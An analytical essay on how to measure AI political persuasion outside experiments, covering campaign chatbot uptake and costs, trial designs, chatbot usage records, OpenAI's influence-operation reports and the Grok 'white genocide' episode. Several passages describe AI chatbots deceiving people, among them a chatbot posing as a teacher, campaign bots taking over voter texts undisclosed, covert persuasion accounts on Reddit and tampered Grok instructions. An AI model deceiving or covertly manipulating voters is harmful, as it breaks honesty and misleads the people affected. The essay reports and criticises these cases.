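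Akillion, a competitor, reported a 2% response rate for nearly 71,000 texts in one campaign, according to CMOtech US. Its best rate was 4.77%, which it described as nearly five times the industry standard, which would be about 1%.

Academics have measured uptake too. In February 2025, Chen and colleagues paid Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. In March, a second ad offered $1 for a conversation. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 typed at least one message and 73 typed at least two.

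| Invitation | Number reached or sent | Conversations or replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad without payment | 14,523 accounts | 55 | 0.4% |
| Ad offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 | 1.2% |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| One Akillion campaign | 71,000 texts | about 1,400 | 2% |

The roughly 8,000 people saw an ad while looking at something else, and most people ignore most ads, so the figure of 73 can't be read as a poll in which 99% refused to discuss politics with an AI. People's behavior after clicking is more informative. More than nine in ten of those who clicked on the unpaid ad typed nothing. In the paid version, 248 people opened the survey and 59% of them said nothing to the chatbot, although 168 left an email address to collect their dollar. The chatbot's opening message was about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, so some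 people may have left because of the topic rather than the AI.

Replies to campaign texts can overstate how many voters will knowingly talk to a chatbot. If a person wrote the first text and it didn't mention AI, a reply shows only that the voter was willing to answer a campaign. Some voters will stop when they realize a machine is answering, and others may never realize it.

Surveys can't easily fill this gap. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the US and UK, asked people to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. Their answers can show how people feel about such outreach, but none of them had to decide whether to reply to a real message.

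Most conversations that do start are short. Santalucia estimated that 10% to 20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts. If that applies to his firm's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one or two texts in every thousand led to an exchange that long. Exchanges of that length are closer to the ones paid volunteers have.

So the imaginary tram campaign's assumption that one voter in a hundred would talk to the chatbot was about right. To match the hidden persuasion about basic income, an openly persuasive chatbot would need to talk to one person in ten, and even the firms' own totals are well below that.

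### Chatbots against campaign ads

A low response rate matters less if each conversation is cheap or unusually persuasive. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of chatbots by comparing them with the video ads that campaigns already buy. Their paper first appeared in May 2025, and the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published it, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

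In their first experiment, in December 2024, they assigned 5,198 paid volunteers to one of four groups (the published version counts 5,150). One group watched an unrelated video. Another watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition rate at state colleges. The other two groups discussed the issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself to one group as an AI and to the other as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso.

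The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive, moving people by 0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to college aid. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, although about a third of participants did not answer the second survey. Nicole was exactly as persuasive as the openly artificial version. This may be a poor test of disclosure, because the greeting shown in the appendix also has the words "AI Assistant" before Nicole's introduction. If participants saw that label, few would have believed that Nicole was a real teacher.

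The video was much longer than a normal campaign ad, so in March 2025 the team ran a second experiment with ads of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer Claude model and 5,267 people. Each participant either saw an ad, talked to a chatbot or watched an unrelated video.

| Position argued for | Ad (percentage points) | Chatbot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 19.1 | 20.3 |
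| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| No increase in the minimum wage | 9.7 | 12.5 |

Across the three issues, ads and chatbots won over the same share of people. On the full five-point scale, the ads did slightly better. The chatbots were told to keep each message under 60 words, and they typically wrote about 280 words per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that limiting length and speed erased the AI's lead over expert debaters, so chatbots that wrote more might have beaten the ads.

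A follow-up in August 2025 seems to confirm this. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models on 12,988 people and found that the models raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. They conclude that gains in AI capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

Their results don't support that explanation very well. The older chatbot also raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points. The gap between chatbot and ad opened because the video did worse than the earlier ad, which gained 19.1. On the minimum wage, the newer models gained 13.6 points and the older one 12.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison with an ad is also weaker on that issue, because a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page. The researchers instead used the ad's effect from the March experiment,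 which fell from 9.7 points to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The newer chatbots may well be more persuasive than ads, but they were hardly more persuasive than the older one, even though they wrote more than twice as much.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimate that it costs $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot and $100 with a video ad. Hedrih gives the published range as $48 to $75. The calculation is short:

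**cost per persuaded voter = cost per person who gets the message ÷ effect on that person**

For the effect of a chatbot, they used 5 percentage points, roughly what remained after a month in the first experiment. Twenty completed conversations would then produce one additional supporter. They had three prices for a conversation:

- The unpaid ad cost $199.74 for 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added 5 cents. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74.
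- The ad that offered $1 cost $96.35, plus $168 in gift cards, for 102 conversations. With the 5 cents for the model, that is $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded voter.
- A conversation with a paid volunteer on Prolific cost $2.39, or $48 per persuaded voter.

An unskippable YouTube video ad cost about 5 cents per view in the 2024 election, according to campaign professionals. The researchers also asked 12 experts how much of the ad's effect would survive outside an experiment, where viewers look away. Their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, which reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05 and put the cost at $100 per persuaded voter (5 cents divided by 0.0005).

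The term "persuaded voter" overstates the result, which is one additional person who tells a survey a month later that they support a policy. Nobody measured votes. The 5-point estimate is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect on support for in-state tuition, but their appendix gives 7 points for that question, and 5 is about the average of their three questions. Using 7 would reduce all the prices by more than a quarter without changing which method is cheaper.

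The comparison depends almost entirely on the experts' estimates. At 5 cents per view and an effect of 5 points, the ad's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives, $50 if 2% survives, which is about the same as the chatbot, and $7 at the experts' median of 14%. Google's price range for these ads, 0.3 to 0.8 cents per view, was also much lower than the professionals' figure. The researchers chose the cautious figures because earlier field experiments had often found minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion.

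They made no such reduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge that this may overstate its effect, since people from Prolific engaged with it more than those from Meta did. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because someone who types answers is paying attention, while a video can play with nobody watching. But a campaign's chatbot is also openly partisan, which could make it less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read that a model was biased against their party moved 28% less.

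The answer also depends on uptake. Showing the unpaid ad cost about 1.4 cents per account, so the cost of a conversation is:

**cost per conversation = 1.4 cents ÷ share who start a conversation + 5 cents**

The table shows what happens if uptake changes while the price of showing the ad stays the same. The last column reduces the chatbot's effect to 14%, as the median expert did for the ad.

| Share who start a conversation | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, full effect | Cost per persuaded voter, 14% of the effect |
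|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $13.80 | $276 | $1,972 |
| 0.38% (observed) | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| 1% | $1.43 | $29 | $204 |
| 5% | $0.33 | $7 | $46 |

If uptake fell from 0.38% to 0.28%, the chatbot would lose its advantage over an ad that persuades voters for $100 each. The 95% interval for uptake, based on only 55 conversations, runs from about 0.28% to 0.49%, so chance alone could account for nearly that large a difference. If a campaign got 5% of people to talk and the full effect carried over, it could persuade voters for about $7 each, which would only match the ad at the experts' median.

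At these prices, the chatbot could not have been more cost-effective than ads if a conversation and an ad view were equally persuasive in real life. Running the model cost 5 cents per conversation, as much as an ad view, and the campaign would also have had to pay to find people to talk to. Cheaper models would change this, and so would stronger evidence that conversations keep more of their effect than ads do.

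Chen and colleagues also worry about scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. They estimate that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000. Showing the $1 ad to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000, which sounds like more, but only because it would reach three times as many people. Per person reached, the two are almost equal:

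**chatbot: 0.9% who engage × 5 points ≈ 0.044 points**

**video ad: everyone × 0.05 points = 0.05 points**

At the median expert's figure of 14%, the ad's effect per person reached would be 0.7 points, about 16 times the chatbot's. The low price of a conversation therefore doesn't show that chatbots could sway an electorate. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

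### What human campaigners achieve

Human campaigners have trouble persuading people too. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. The best estimate of their effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

Kalla and Broockman found exceptions. Contact changed voters' minds when it came long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect then faded. It also worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact was more likely to persuade voters in primaries and ballot measure campaigns than in general elections, because voters couldn't simply choose by party.

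Lin and colleagues' chatbot moved support for a presidential candidate by 2 or 3 points, which looks better than the estimate of zero from the 49 field experiments. But the main measurement came immediately after the conversation, when human persuasion also appears to work. The volunteers had all agreed to talk, while campaigns in the field experiments had to deal with people who didn't open the door or answer the phone. A fair comparison would test a chatbot under the same conditions.

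### Randomizing a campaign's outreach

Campaigns contact voters without asking for research consent, and they rarely have the money to contact everyone. They can therefore choose at random whom to contact, and researchers can learn from the result. A trial of AI conversations could work like this:

1. The campaign takes the official list of registered voters and adds phone numbers.
2. A polling firm asks some of these voters for their views, without mentioning the campaign.
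3. Software randomly assigns each voter to an invitation to talk to the chatbot, a standard text message or no message.
4. The campaign sends the messages and records who replies.
5. After the election, researchers check public turnout records, which show who voted but not for whom. To measure opinions, the polling firm surveys all three groups in the same way.
6. The researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, including everyone who never replied.

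The difference between the chatbot group and the group without a message is the intent-to-treat effect of the whole effort. Comparing the chatbot group with the standard text group shows whether the AI adds anything to an ordinary text.

Turnout records are a better outcome measure than surveys in one respect, because they cover nearly everyone on the list and require nothing of the voters. Surveys cover only the people who answer them, who tend to differ from other voters. Velez and colleagues found, for example, that the people who joined their trial were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. But turnout records can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

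Low uptake means this design needs a very large sample. Suppose 2% of voters reply, about half of all voters turn out, and a conversation raises turnout by 5 percentage points among those who reply. Turnout across the whole group then rises by only 0.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the researchers would need about 3.9 million voters in each group, which is more than the population of many states.

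Canvassing researchers have a good solution to this problem. In a 2016 experiment on prejudice against transgender people, Broockman and Kalla had canvassers knock on every door and discuss either prejudice or an unrelated subject, recycling. They could then limit the comparison to people who opened the door, because the same kinds of people did so in both groups.

A campaign could do the same with texts by sending everyone an identical first message and randomizing only those who reply. Half would get the persuasive chatbot, and half would get one that talks about something else. To detect the same 5-point effect, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each half. At a 2% reply rate, that takes about 157,000 texts, instead of an experiment involving nearly 8 million voters. Multiplying the result by the reply rate gives the effect on everyone who received a text, excluding any effect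 of the first message. Knowing who voted in earlier elections would reduce the numbers further.

No trial of this kind with a measured effect on votes or opinions seems to be public. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion "in the wild" and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. The lack of published results is weak support for that conclusion, because a campaign that found a large effect would have little reason to tell its opponents. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients don't want to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react.

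### Academic advice and undisclosed chatbots

The usual ethical argument for such trials is that voters would get the texts anyway, and the researchers only decide at random who gets them. This is convincing when a campaign has already written its messages and bought its software, but much less so if the researchers design the chatbot, because some of the persuasion wouldn't have happened without them. A review board could ask the campaign to show what it had planned to send before the researchers got involved.

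A board may not have to review the trial if the campaign sends the texts and removes the names before sharing its data, because the academics could then argue that they have no human subjects under the Common Rule. Cornell relied on a similar division of labor with Facebook. The voters' experience is the same whoever sends the texts, so academics who helped plan the trial should seek a review even if the rule does not require one.

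Working with a campaign avoids one problem of the Montana mailers, since campaigns already register and report their spending, but it also means that the academics' advice helps one side win. If 1,570 people talk to the persuasive chatbot and 5% of them vote who otherwise wouldn't have, the trial adds about 80 voters. That would almost never change the result of a race for governor, but it could decide a town council seat. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing large, uncompetitive races or offering the same help to both parties.

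Campaigns also use the chatbots to learn what each voter wants and to shape later messages, according to NPR. A voter who tells a chatbot why she worries about medical bills may not expect the campaign to keep her answer, let alone share it with a university. Researchers don't need the text of the conversations to study turnout, so they could leave the text with the campaign.

Many of these chatbots speak in the voice of the candidate, so it is especially important to disclose that they are machines. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in 2026. Elsewhere, a voter may reply to a text that a person wrote without knowing that software has taken over. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, a texting company that offers a competing kind of service, told NPR that he considers it unethical to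 use generative AI to communicate with voters. He thinks a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but defeat the purpose.

Academics should insist that voters be told they are texting with an AI, even where the law doesn't require it, since helping to hide the AI would make them responsible for a deception that voters never agreed to. Disclosure would also make the trial more useful, because experiments with volunteers can't show how many voters would stop replying to a labeled AI. A campaign could measure this by disclosing the AI to everyone before any persuasion begins, and randomizing whether the disclosure comes in the first text or in the chatbot's first reply.

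## What usage records, influence operations and sudden system changes can show

Some evidence about AI persuasion builds up without any researcher intervening. AI companies keep records of what people ask their chatbots, and they catch propagandists who use their products. Occasionally a chatbot changes overnight, which gives researchers a natural experiment.

### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

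Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, that 0.01% would be only about 25 conversations, and chance alone could have made it 15 or 35.

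Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that interest in politics rose sharply by Election Day, when about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

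Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports a lower share for that year, when election-related activity made up just over 1% of use in the weeks before the presidential election. That figure is an average over several weeks and includes other companies' software that runs on Claude, so comparing it with the 5% reached on a single day in the consumer app exaggerates the growth.

Definitions matter even more. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses a different Anthropic dataset, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, ranking it next to home furnishing. That is less than a tenth of the 5.75%, probably because Anthropic's broader category also includes topics such as policy research and help with government services. Only 3% of the political conversations, or about 0.015% of all conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation. This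 is close to Anthropic's 0.01% for voting advice, although the two categories differ.

All these figures are only rough measures of exposure, because they count conversations instead of people and include replies that persuade nobody, such as those about registration deadlines. They also don't measure outcomes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. This would appear in a usage record as one request for voting advice, with no way to tell whether she took the advice or would have chosen Bass anyway.

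Outside researchers face the same limit. In 2026 Anthropic let three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, each study roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, which Claude answered for each conversation, and received only grouped descriptions and totals. This protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from linking a conversation to what the user thought before and after it.

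### Adding opinions to the records

Users could supply the missing link themselves by donating their conversations. A study could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit a panel and ask its members for their views on several issues.
2. Members who consent download their chatbot history, delete whatever they want to keep private and hand over the rest.
3. Software marks which conversations touched on which issues, and which side the replies favored.
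4. The researchers ask for the same views again, preferably more than once.
5. They compare changes of opinion among people who discussed an issue with changes among those who didn't.

The comparison in step 5 suffers from self-selection. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure probably hasn't decided, and might have changed her mind that month without the chatbot. A better test would compare people who asked about the same measure, some of whom got a favorable answer and some an unfavorable one. Even then, the way people phrase a question affects the answer they get.

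The panel would have to be large. Participants in the trial on basic income held about 64 conversations each in eight weeks. At that pace, 5,000 donors would produce 320,000 conversations. If the shares Anthropic found in October held, about 1,600 of these would concern elections, and donors would ask for voting advice in about 32. A study that ran through Election Day would collect many more.

The basic income trial did link conversations to repeated surveys, but on a service its researchers had built. Studies that link donated conversations from a commercial chatbot to repeated surveys of political opinions are hard to find. Social media researchers have shown that the approach works. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of about 1,500 American Twitter users whom they had surveyed more than once during the 2016 campaign. They matched the answers to posts that could have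 appeared in each person's feed from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that there was no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

### A scale for how far propaganda spreads

The Russian accounts were part of an influence operation, an attempt to sway public debate at least partly by covert means. Investigators who uncover one usually have no surveys, so *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed rating operations by how far their content travels. Nimmo is now a principal investigator at OpenAI, which uses his scale to rate the operations it finds.

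| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example | An operation OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content stays in one community on one platform | 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters that died out within hours | China-linked posts attacking OpenAI |
| 2 | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | A pro-China spam network that only its own accounts reacted to | Iranian social media comments |
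| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it | Russian promotion of a supposed expert institute |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | A false story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported | Iranian articles under false names |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
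| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The hacked Democratic Party emails of 2016, which led to resignations | None |

Nimmo thought it impractical to measure changes of opinion while an operation is running, but investigators can track where its content goes. He says a higher category means more potential impact, which may never become actual impact.

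An operation can rank high on Nimmo's scale and have little apparent effect. In one of his own examples, from May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring guns. That puts the operation in Category 6, but fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The study of Twitter users found no measurable effect on opinions from the same agency's posts, although Nimmo counts its late-2016 operation among those that influenced policy.

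### What OpenAI has caught

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, rose above Category 2. In October 2024 the company put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, mainly because of its apparent "information partnerships", which OpenAI later concluded were probably fictional. By August 2025 the main X account of Newstop Africa, one of the operation's brands, had 172 followers, and none of its top posts had more than four retweets.

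Most later operations did little better. In June 2026 OpenAI described two China-linked campaigns, one of which posed as Americans who opposed new data centers. OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns and notes that OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it wants more data centers. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI put the effort at the low end of Category 3.

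OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two operations that went further, both using front organizations or fake journalists. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their social media comments attracted little attention. The Russian operators mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

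A denial shows that a claim reached officials and worried them, but not how many people believed it or how many still did after the denial.

The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its highest-reaching episode began in Peru, where the operators said they had posed as an education authority and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist, because his movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms, citing a Peruvian outlet, that one such event took place. After a Polish report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

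The operation got its high rating because of the politician's response, but the politician may well have held that view already. The episode is also poor evidence about AI, because the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI mostly did not see them creating campaign material with its models. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. AI contributed most clearly in the Iranian case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped produce text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Helping text get past editors is an effect on exposure.

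### Operations that nobody catches

The 30 covert influence operations that OpenAI had exposed by October 2026 may not be typical. The company can only catch people who use its own products, while a careful operator can run a freely downloadable model on private computers. Linvill thinks the Russians were caught partly because they routinely used ChatGPT to save themselves work. If skilled operators are better at hiding, the operations in these reports are weaker than average. But journalists and platforms have more chances to notice an operation that spreads widely, so the exposed operations could also have a wider reach than average.

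The scale can also miss persuasion that doesn't spread. The Zurich experiment on Reddit collected 137 deltas with accounts that mostly argued with one person at a time. Before the moderators exposed it, it would have been Category 1 or, at most, Category 2. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism. It cites a service that Anthropic caught in 2025, whose fake personas promoted clients' political narratives, and proposes a framework that also considers how well such accounts build relationships and join communities.

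That would describe more operations, but it still wouldn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind. OpenAI has acknowledged a related gap in one case, where it had too little evidence to assess the covert part of an operation, which included attempts to manipulate people directly. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that assessing influence rigorously requires comparing people's behavior with what they would probably have done without the operation. The Breakout Scale doesn't make that comparison.

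### When a chatbot changes overnight

A sudden change to a chatbot can provide a natural experiment. For several hours on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization.

The usual way to estimate the effect of such an event is called difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers had asked Grok users and other people, before and after May 14, how far they agreed that white South Africans face persecution, on a scale from 0 to 100. Grok users go from 30 to 36, and the others from 25 to 29. The estimate subtracts one change from the other:

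**effect = (36 − 30) − (29 − 25) = 2 points**

The two groups don't need to start at the same level, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful here because two days earlier, a group of white South Africans had arrived in the United States as refugees, and the topic was widely covered in the news. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, had also been posting about it. If the coverage and posts alone would have moved Grok users by 5 points instead of 4, the true effect of the episode is 1 point, not 2. Several surveys before the event would let researchers check whether the groups had been moving together.

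Exposure is an even bigger problem. If 5% of Grok users received one of the strange replies, a 2-point rise across all Grok users would require an implausible 40-point shift among those who saw one. If the replies instead shifted those users by about 9 points, as much as a full conversation with a paid volunteer, the average for all Grok users would rise by only 0.45 points. A survey of 1,000 people per group could not detect that, because its margin of error would be about ±1.7 points, assuming an SD of 30 and a correlation of 0.8 between each person's two answers.

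A better design would compare people who asked Grok something in the first affected hours with people who asked at the same time a day earlier. Both groups use Grok on X, and few people in either chose when to ask because of their views on South Africa. Grok's replies on X were public, so researchers could have identified both groups and asked them to consent to a survey. They would have had to exclude anyone who asked after the story broke, since many of those people wanted to see the malfunction for themselves. Even a good estimate would apply only to a clumsy intervention, because an answer about genocide in a conversation about baseball makes people suspicious in a way that a subtler answer might not.

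Published estimates of how the episode affected opinions are hard to find. The best-known study of a sudden change in chatbot access is about work. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two business days, then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block increased, which would also weaken any study of the ban's effect on opinion.

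*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May 2026. The dates of primaries have nothing to do with Claude, so this is fairly good evidence that elections make people talk to it about politics. The data don't measure users' opinions, so they can't show whether these conversations changed them.

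Outages are less promising because a few hours without a chatbot stop every kind of conversation at once, and on an ordinary day only about one conversation in 200 concerns elections. An outage on Election Day would be more informative, but researchers would need to have surveyed people beforehand.

### What European law lets researchers request

Researchers may be able to obtain some of the missing exposure data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as such. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the Act include harm to civic discourse and elections.

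The researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results available free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The detailed procedure has applied since late October 2025. The Commission says researchers can request, for example, individual histories of what users saw and the results of companies' tests of new features. Those tests could be especially valuable because, if a company has already randomly given some users a different version of a chatbot, researchers can study the results without experimenting on anyone.

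Article 40 probably covers Grok's replies on X, because X is a designated platform. It covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot or part of it. The EU adopted the Act weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act defines a platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public, which fits private conversations badly. A chatbot's web search fits the definition of a search engine better. Even where Article 40 applies, researchers would still need surveys, because companies don't usually have records of their users' opinions before and after a conversation.

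### What the midterms can reveal

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms and acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. If their ads had persuaded voters late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also notes that few voters answered campaign chatbots and that the influence operations in OpenAI's first report gained no traction.

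He also doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China changed anyone's mind, because he sees many bots online but no sign that they persuade people. But readers are least likely to notice the most convincing fake accounts.

His evidence from influence operations is out of date. The first report covered the spring of 2024, and the Russian operation in Category 5 became public more than a month before his essay. That operation doesn't demonstrate persuasion either, but it gained the kind of traction he says was missing.

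The ads are a poor test of what the experiments measured, because viewers can't ask questions of a video ad, even one with AI-generated pictures. If the AI-generated ads failed, they may have failed for the same reasons as other ads.

The polls can't settle the matter. A voter persuaded by an ad in September would give pollsters her new preference in October, so the change would appear in both the polls and the result. The gap between the polls and the result reflects only late changes and errors in reaching voters and predicting turnout. Those errors can easily amount to several points.

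A more basic problem with election totals is that nobody knows what they would have been without the AI. Suppose the ads raised the Republican margin by half a point, so the party lost by 8 points instead of 8.5. The result would look like a failure even though the ads worked. Going by Vargiu and Nai's estimate for political advertising, a successful ad should have an effect of about this size.

Comparing races would be better, since some had more AI advertising than others and a national polling error would affect both kinds. Suppose the remaining errors have an SD of 4 points from race to race, and analysts compare 15 races with heavy AI advertising and 15 with little:

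**margin of error ≈ 1.96 × 4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 2.9 points**

They would need nearly 500 races in each group to reduce that to half a point, but the House of Representatives has only 435 seats. The calculation also assumes that campaigns chose at random where to advertise, when they actually spend most where a race is close or going badly. This could make effective ads look useless.

The midterms make very large effects unlikely. If $187 million of advertising had moved voters by 10 points, as some conversations with paid volunteers do, Republicans would probably not have lost so badly. Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is that people in experiments, unlike voters, have volunteered their attention. This also fits the low uptake of campaign chatbots and the small effect in the basic income trial.

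But his evidence mostly concerns unsolicited messages to voters. People who ask an assistant about a judicial race are seeking information themselves, often with no party label to guide them. In Anthropic's records, people ask for this kind of help more often in such contests, where a few hundred votes can matter and polls are rare.
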